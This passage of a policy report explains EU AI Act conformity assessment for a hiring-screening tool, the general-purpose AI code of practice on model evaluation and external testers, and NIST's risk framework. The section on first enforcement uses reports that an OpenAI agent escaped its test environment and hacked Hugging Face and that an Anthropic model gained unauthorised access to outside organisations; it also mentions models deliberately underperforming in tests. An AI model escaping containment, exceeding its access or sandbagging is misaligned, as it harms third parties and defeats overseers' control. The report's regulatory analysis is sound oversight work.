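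Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. A new Article 4a lets providers use such data when they can't find or correct bias by other means, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not give other parties access. These safeguards for applicants make it difficult for an independent researcher to repeat the vendor's test on the same data. A test that compares women with men is easier to repeat, because EU law doesn't class a person's sex as specially protected data.

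The vendor also depends on the company that supplies its language model. Under Article 25 the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide so that the vendor can comply. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The supplier has separate duties if its product is a general-purpose AI model.

### Internal control: the route for hiring tools

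Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a conformity assessment procedure. Hiring tools follow the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, which has three steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It then verifies that the tool's design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

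The screening tool's vendor would do most of the work before these steps. It should start the assessment with a file that describes version 3.1, the CVs it used, the chosen measure of fairness, and the procedures and results of its tests. Annex IV, which lists the file's contents, requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Annex VI doesn't require a new test, so an employee could complete the assessment from the file alone.

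If the vendor is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. It attaches the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and registers the tool in a public EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years, but no outsider has to read it before the first employer uses the tool.

The vendor has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the underlying language model could easily qualify, while a small correction to how the tool reads dates probably would not. The vendor makes the first judgment in both cases.

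### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, the other procedure, a provider cannot sell its system until an outside organisation, called a notified body, approves it. The provider chooses the notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This prevents it from applying to several and using the most lenient. It also means that two notified bodies will rarely examine the same system, so the procedure produces little evidence of whether they would agree.

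The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system, then the technical documentation for the particular AI system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out its powers, which increase if the evidence is inadequate:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its task requires, including through a remote connection.
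- It can require further evidence or further tests from the provider.
- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- It can have access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient.

A system that passes receives a certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. The notified body must refuse to certify a system that fails, and give detailed reasons. If the training data are the problem, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically, may test the AI system again, and must assess any change that could affect compliance.

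Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII is the Act's most thorough form of third-party assurance, but few of the uses in Annex III require it. According to the European Union's explanation of the Digital Omnibus, only the biometric systems in Annex III involve notified bodies. The list of codes that defines what notified bodies may assess has no code for hiring tools. A vendor of a hiring tool could still hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report would not be a certificate under Annex VII.

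| System | Procedure | Who assesses | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics (hiring, education, credit, policing and others) | Annex VI | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
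| Biometrics, where those standards and specifications are missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A (medical devices, toys, lifts and others) | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

There are two exceptions. First, when a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions goes through Annex VII, a public market surveillance authority replaces the commercial notified body (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 43*). Second, some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI to a product, but they must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the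 AI requirements.

Notified bodies are in short supply, so the Digital Omnibus temporarily allows those already approved under the product laws to assess the AI in those products. Their existing approval must have covered certain requirements on independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### What authorities can demand after sale

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can inspect much more of the screening tool than its buyers can. Under Article 74, the vendor must give them full access to its documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. General EU rules on market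 surveillance also let them inspect premises without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity. An authority could therefore pose as an employer, buy the tool and run its own CVs through it.

National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the vendor's documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This is probably the closest the Act comes to having the vendor's fairness test independently repeated, although the authority could use a different method.

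The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a system when the same company or group of companies makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products under Annex I. The Office can order access to systems, inspect premises and appoint independent experts and auditors. A national authority would still supervise the screening tool, because its vendor licenses the language model from someone else, but the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool made by the model's developer.

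Penalties for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Authorities can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market.

Members of the public have fewer ways to check the tool. The EU database will contain the vendor's declaration and instructions for use, so a university could read how accurate the vendor says the tool is and on which groups it measured this, but would have no right to the test data. Once the duties apply, the employer must tell the rejected applicant that it used a high-risk system, and she can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which can access the test data.

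### Traceable, but not necessarily reproducible

The words "traceability", "verify" and "reproducible" occur in the Act with very different force.

"Traceability" appears in Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events so that people can trace how they functioned. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. The annexes on declarations and registration also use the word, but only for a reference the provider must give to identify the system. All these requirements bind the provider.

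The Act uses "verify" more often, and its meaning depends on who must do it. Article 34 requires notified bodies to verify that systems conform, which can involve the data, tests and model access described in Annex VII. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its own processes. Importers must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment and drawn up the documentation, which they could do without running the screening tool. Distributors must verify that the CE marking, declaration and instructions are present.

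The word "reproducible" does not appear in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act or in either annex on conformity assessment. The nearest requirement, in Articles 9 and 15, is that a system perform consistently. This is closer to repeatability, and the provider decides how to measure it. "Reproducible" does appear in the new ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. A system can be illegal if producing such images is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. In the ban, the word describes a harm that users can bring about repeatedly, not a test result that another laboratory can obtain.

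An authority can still check a great deal from logs and documentation. Suppose the rejected applicant complains about her score of 41. The log may show that version 3.1 scored her CV on 4 March, and the documentation may show that the vendor tested version 3.0 but not 3.1. The authority would have found a serious problem without rerunning the system. It could also compare the signed test reports with the accuracy figures in the instructions, or discover that the test data contained no one with a career gap.

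Reproducing her score would also require the exact inputs and settings from that day and a working copy of version 3.1. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, so the hiring vendor has to decide what its own logs should contain. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for a complaint that develops slowly. The duty to keep documentation for ten years doesn't cover a working copy of each version, and the supplier may have withdrawn the language model by the time someone tries to reproduce the score.

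Even complete logs of the software may not show the cause of a bad decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the applicant's case, the log might show her score but not whether the recruiter opened her CV before rejecting her.

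### Harmonised standards

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and technical standards are supposed to make these phrases specific enough to test. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers, though they can challenge this presumption with evidence. A provider may comply in another way but must show that its method meets the requirements. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate for it does not create this presumption.

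Only one of the planned standards, EN 18286, has clearly completed the process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. A vote on its formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, announced its publication in July as the first standard supporting the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

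The drafts that deal more directly with the behaviour of AI systems are further behind. They include prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229, a trustworthiness framework that covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness ("pr" marks a draft). The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes standards on risk management, data quality and human oversight as still in development. According to VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, another draft, prEN 18285, is meant to give notified bodies a common structure for their assessments, including the types of evidence each requirement needs. It could make two bodies more likely to reach the same conclusion.

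The vendor of the screening tool can show that it has sound testing procedures by following EN 18286, the first of the standards to be approved. The standard does not settle which measure of fairness to use or how small a difference between women and men is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this verification covers the vendor's procedures, not the tool's results.

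Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have applied standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system itself. Until those exist, they need a notified body to assess the system.

To work faster, the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to publish drafts without a final vote if the public consultation, known as the enquiry, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. Companies may therefore have to apply a first edition with known faults. EN 18286 seems to have gone to a vote anyway.

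There is also a dispute over who writes the standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of the process and the range of experts on JTC 21, the committee responsible for the AI standards. This matters because a technical committee that sets an acceptable error rate also decides how many people may suffer an error.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

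The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards, guidance, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. Applying the duties on the original date would, in its view, have raised costs by more than keeping that date could justify and led countries to interpret the rules differently. There is also a good argument that waiting for the standards improves the quality of assurance. Without them, vendors would each have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy meant, so their declarations would be hard to compare, and many would have to redo their assessments when the standards appeared.

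The argument against delay is that the duties do not depend on the standards. Articles 9 to 15 have been public since 2024, and standards are a voluntary way of meeting them. The vendor of a hiring tool doesn't need a notified body, so it could have tested the tool for bias and documented the result by August 2026. Job applicants will go another 16 months without the Act's high-risk protections, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The delay also rewards companies that did little to prepare. It is easier to defend for medical devices and biometrics than for the hiring tool, because their providers may need outside assessors who are not yet available.

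The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. Under Article 111, systems already on the market when the duties begin are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If the vendor lawfully sells version 3.1 to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to others in 2028 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

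Most AI products change often, so many of them may come under the Act quite soon. But the exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old design, even if a better one would treat applicants more fairly.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics of Annex VI can object that it leaves a lot to the vendor, which chooses the measure of fairness, sets the threshold, selects the test data, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then assesses its own file. All of this is first-party assurance, but an employer can't tell that from the CE marking alone, because products that a notified body has examined carry the same marking, though the body's identification number should appear beside it.

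EU legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, according to the Act's preamble, certifiers had experience with product safety but much less with the risks posed by other AI systems. Requiring third-party assessment for every Annex III system would have created long queues for a small number of notified bodies, and assessors still learning the work would have issued some of the certificates. Providers that assess their own systems must still produce a detailed file, sign a declaration that makes them legally responsible, and hand over their data if an authority asks. They risk a large fine if they are dishonest, and they may discover problems while writing the file.

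That defence relies on authorities finding bad systems after sale. Carnahan and Phelps thought self-declaration suitable where penalties and recalls can deal with unsafe products, and it works best when failures are visible. Someone who gets a shock from a faulty kettle complains, but an applicant whom the screening tool wrongly rejects sees only a rejection and can't compare her score with those of equally qualified men. Complaints alone are unlikely to reveal a biased tool, so authorities would have to select hiring tools for inspection without waiting for a complaint. Several countries were late in setting up these authorities.

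Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend Annex VII to hiring tools and most other Annex III systems without a new law. It must consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence about internal control will have to come largely from authorities that inspect vendors' files and test their products, because nearly all vendors will declare their own products compliant.

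## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The screening tool runs on a language model that its vendor licenses from another company. The AI Act calls such models general-purpose AI models and has separate rules for them. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not these rules. Model providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

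Most providers must document their model, share the necessary information with companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

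### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the most capable models and could have a significant impact across the EU, for example on public health or security. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission estimates that training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

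A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the model's parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

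The experts who drafted the safety part of the code of practice assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

### The code and its signatories

The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk.

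The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that signs can therefore point to its adherence, while one that does not must convince the Commission by other means. Signing doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, but signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

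The list of signatories comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
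| Not on the list | Meta, which declined to sign; Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

Many of the 21 full signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter currently requires nothing of them.

### What a model evaluation must satisfy

Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination. But the chapter does not require a developer to test how its model scores CVs from women and men, so the screening tool's vendor still has to do that itself.

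Lighter tests are enough at intermediate points in development. Before release, the developer must carry out a full assessment with evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". The chapter divides this rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that can solve 30% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. It reports that its model solved 40 of them, or 20%.

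**Internal validity** means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". The test would fail this requirement if a faulty network setting had stopped the model from starting 80 of the tasks. The model would then have solved 40 of the 120 tasks it could attempt, or 33%, which is above the developer's limit.

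**External validity** means that the result can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Suppose the network works, but the developer stops every attempt after ten minutes, while its customers let the model work on a problem all day. The 20% figure may be right for ten-minute attempts, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with more time.

**Reproducibility** is "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. A developer would fail this requirement if an engineer adjusted the prompts by hand during the test and kept no record, because a second team that got a different score on the same tasks could not tell whether the first score was wrong or the two teams had run different tests.

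A reproducible result can still be wrong, since a second team that copied the faulty network setting would probably get about 20% too.

Developers must also make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, which is known as elicitation. They must match the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario, use tools like those customers are likely to connect, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. If the decision to release depends on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the developer must test those safeguards against people trying to get round them.

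### When outsiders must test the model

The chapter requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the model. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The developer chooses them, and the definition doesn't expressly rule out paying them a fee.

The first of two exemptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, have no known difference that would make it more dangerous, and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. This exemption suits smaller and cheaper versions, but a developer could hardly use it for a flagship model that outperforms everything before it. The reference model can be one that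 was on the market before the chapter was published, so it need not have had an external evaluation. The developer runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison.

The second exemption applies if the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

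External evaluators must get adequate access and resources, on the same terms as the developer's own test teams:

- Access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activity, its raw outputs before the software turns them into text, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
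- Enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass a particular test.

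Evaluators have further rights once the model is on the market. The developer must publish criteria for choosing them and give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules on security and user data, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rights don't apply to "similarly safe or safer" models.

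### The model report, and what the public sees

A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model. The signatory can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Unlike a notified body, the AI Office doesn't have to give its approval before the release.

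The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods. The developer attaches any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If there was no external evaluation, the developer must justify the exemption. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines the case for release, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

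The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to show what a test looks like but not to find most errors. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would all look normal 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 50 samples, that chance falls below 1%. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, but it must first suspect that it needs more.

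The public gets much less, since signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but need not include the test tasks, the code or any sample of the model's answers. The screening tool's vendor might read that its supplier considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable, but be unable to check the figure behind that judgment.

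### The Commission's powers

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information from a model provider under Article 91. Article 93 lets it order the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company that gives it false, incomplete or misleading answers or refuses it access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

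Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives two grounds for doing so: to check compliance, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel's experts must be independent of AI providers. The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software query it) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

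The detailed rules for these evaluations have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft rules expressly covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the infrastructure the model runs on (LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*). With the weights and the developer's test code, an appointed expert could rerun an evaluation almost exactly. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to have evaluations rerun or to publish the results.

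### First uses

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

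Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in an interview (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission's questions to AI developers include how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. She did not say which developers received the questions.

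Before the AI Office sent its first requests, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent both companies requests about these incidents after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

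It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing. Both companies signed the code, which also commits them to managing risks during development. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission might not be able to fine a company for breaking a commitment that goes beyond the law.

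By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported that Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, so at least part of this testing was probably done with the company's consent rather than under Article 92. No fine or Article 92 evaluation had become public by early December 2026.

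### How strong the reproducibility requirement is

Unlike the high-risk rules, the code requires test results to be reproducible. But this requirement appears only in the code, so Meta, for example, could propose another way of meeting Article 55. The Commission would then have to decide whether an evaluation that nobody can repeat is still "state of the art".

Signatories don't have to arrange a reproduction either. The chapter lists examples, joined by "and/or", of how they may show that a result is reproducible: independent third parties reproduce or peer-review the work, the developer securely gives the AI Office adequate amounts of its test data, code and documentation, or the developer uses publicly available APIs, standards and tools. A developer that relied on the last of these could argue that it had met the requirement even if nobody had repeated the test.

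| Who could repeat the test | With what | Who would learn that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Everything | The developer, and the AI Office if the result is relevant to the model report |
| An external evaluator before release | The model, plus test sets and earlier results as appropriate | The developer; the AI Office, if confidentiality agreements allow; the public, if the evaluator is free to publish |
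| An external evaluator after release | Free access to the model, but no guaranteed access to the developer's test code | The developer first, then the public if the evaluator publishes |
| The AI Office or its appointed experts | The model report, anything they request, and the model itself under Article 92 | The Commission and probably the developer; others only if the Commission tells them |
| A university or a customer | The product on sale and the published summary | Anyone they choose to tell, though they can't show that they ran the same test |

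External evaluators are the people most likely to repeat a developer's test, but their task is to evaluate the model, so they may reasonably prefer to design their own. A new test can reveal dangers the developer missed, but it does not show whether the developer's figure of 20% was right.

Suppose an evaluator reruns the 200 hacking tasks after release and gets 34%. If the tasks are independent trials, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight percentage points, so this one probably has another cause. The evaluator tells the developer, which must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to think the finding materially undermines its case for release. The developer must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the developer decides that the evaluator made a mistake, it may conclude that no update is necessary,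 and the AI Office might learn of the dispute only when the evaluator publishes the result or contacts the office directly.

A result of 24% would be harder to interpret, because the chapter requires "consistent" results without setting a tolerance.

As with high-risk systems, the ten-year duty to keep documentation doesn't cover a working copy of the model, so someone who doubts a result in 2030 may have the method but no model to run it on.

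The AI Office is best placed to carry out reproductions, because it can obtain both the materials and the model, but it is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. If ten companies each released two models a year, and the unit repeated one evaluation per model for each of the four main risks, it would have to repeat 80 evaluations a year. If three people spent 20 days on each, the work would take 4,800 working days, or about 60% of what 36 people can do in a year. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

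### Confidentiality, cost and access

Developers argued against compulsory external evaluation while the code was a draft. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, asked for the code to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. It argued that the science was immature, that few outside experts could assess the risks, and that there were no good criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. It also cited the Act's preamble, which allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate.

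The objection about expertise is still partly valid. The AI Office was still developing its requirements when the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on qualifications for external evaluators. A developer could pay for a month of testing and get a report from a firm with little relevant experience. The testing is also expensive, since the developer has to supply computing power and engineers and may have to postpone a release while its competitors go ahead.

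Some tests raise more serious confidentiality concerns than others. A version of the model without safeguards would be valuable to criminals, and detailed access to a model's workings could help someone steal it. Test questions about biological weapons may be dangerous to publish. Even harmless questions lose their value if they become public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not.

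The evaluators argue that limited access produces falsely reassuring results. A tester who sees only the public version may record a refusal and conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability, even though an attacker could remove the safeguard and find that ability. Without the full record of a test, the tester also can't tell a failed attempt from a software fault. The chapter reflects much of this argument by requiring help with faults and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates".

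Although there is good reason to keep hazardous tests secret from the public, that is a poor reason to withhold them from a vetted evaluator or the AI Office. External evaluators already have to maintain suitable information security and, if they need confidential material, agree to protect it. Evaluators are in a weaker position on access, which need only be "adequate", and the developer first decides what that means. An evaluator who disagrees can refuse the job or complain to the AI Office, but the code doesn't let it compel the developer to provide more.

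## The US: the NIST risk management framework and its testing guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate companies. Congress called for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary, and any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI may follow all or part of it. The screening tool's vendor, the supplier of its language model and an employer in New York could each use it for their own share of the work.

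### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. The vendor of the screening tool might notice under Map that many applicants for shop jobs have career gaps, compare pass rates for those applicants under Measure, and decide under Manage whether to fix the tool, restrict its use or withdraw it.

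NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. A valid system meets the requirements of its intended use, and a reliable one performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the screening tool scored CVs by their length, it would not be valid for choosing shop staff, even if it were secure and its scores were consistent.

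NIST uses "third party" more broadly than ISO and IEC do. In the framework, the term covers outside suppliers of data, software and models as well as outside evaluators. A vendor that advertises "third-party risk management" under the NIST framework may therefore mean that it monitors its language model supplier, not that an independent auditor has examined its tool.

### What Measure recommends and what it leaves open

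NIST calls the work under Measure "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV). NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) explains how the four terms relate. Evaluation is the broadest term, meaning any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one way to evaluate, using a specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits a particular use. The vendor could verify in its own office that the tool reads every common file format. To validate the tool for a supermarket, the vendor would need to know which jobs the supermarket is filling and who applies for them.

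The framework lists 22 outcomes under Measure. The table shows those that matter most for checking a claim about the tool.

| Subject | What NIST recommends | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of risks | Start with the most significant, and document any it will not or cannot measure | Which risks are the most significant |
| Test materials | Document the test sets, metrics and tools | How much detail to record, and who may read it |
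| Test conditions | Demonstrate performance in conditions similar to real use | How similar they must be |
| Validity and reliability | Demonstrate both, and document how far the results generalise | What counts as a demonstration |
| Fairness | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Which measure to use and how large a difference to accept |
| Assessors | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both | Which of these to use |

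NIST's wording on assessors lets a vendor keep the whole assessment in-house by using an employee from another team, although ISO/IEC would class that person's work as first-party assessment. NIST calls it best practice to separate the people who build models from those who verify them, and says that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. But it recommends no minimum access for an outside assessor, so a vendor could hire one and show them only a summary.

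The repeatability requirement is similarly loose. An organisation that completes the Measure function should have "objective, repeatable, or scalable" processes in place, so a process could qualify by being scalable without being repeatable. NIST does not ask for a second party to obtain the same result. Still, a vendor that documented its test sets, metrics and tools as NIST recommends would have recorded most of what another laboratory needs to repeat the tests. NIST also wants organisations to measure risks openly and transparently, which is an argument for sharing those records.

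NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. It says that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks. But if two vendors found that their tools passed women at 0.8 times the rate of men, one could withdraw its tool, the other could keep selling, and both could say they had followed the framework. NIST also says that its recommended actions are not a checklist, so a bare claim to "comply with the NIST framework" has no fixed meaning that an auditor could check.

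This flexibility was reasonable in 2023 because, as NIST acknowledged, experts had not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and a single threshold for hiring tools, medical devices and chatbots would have been arbitrary. NIST expected others to write "profiles" that adapt the framework to one setting, and gave hiring as an example. A detailed hiring profile could settle much of what the table leaves open. NIST also left for future work whether organisations that use the framework end up with more trustworthy systems.

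### Recording a benchmark test so that others can repeat it

NIST's more recent guidance is much more detailed about records. On 30 January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests frontier models before release, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. In these evaluations, software gives a language model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

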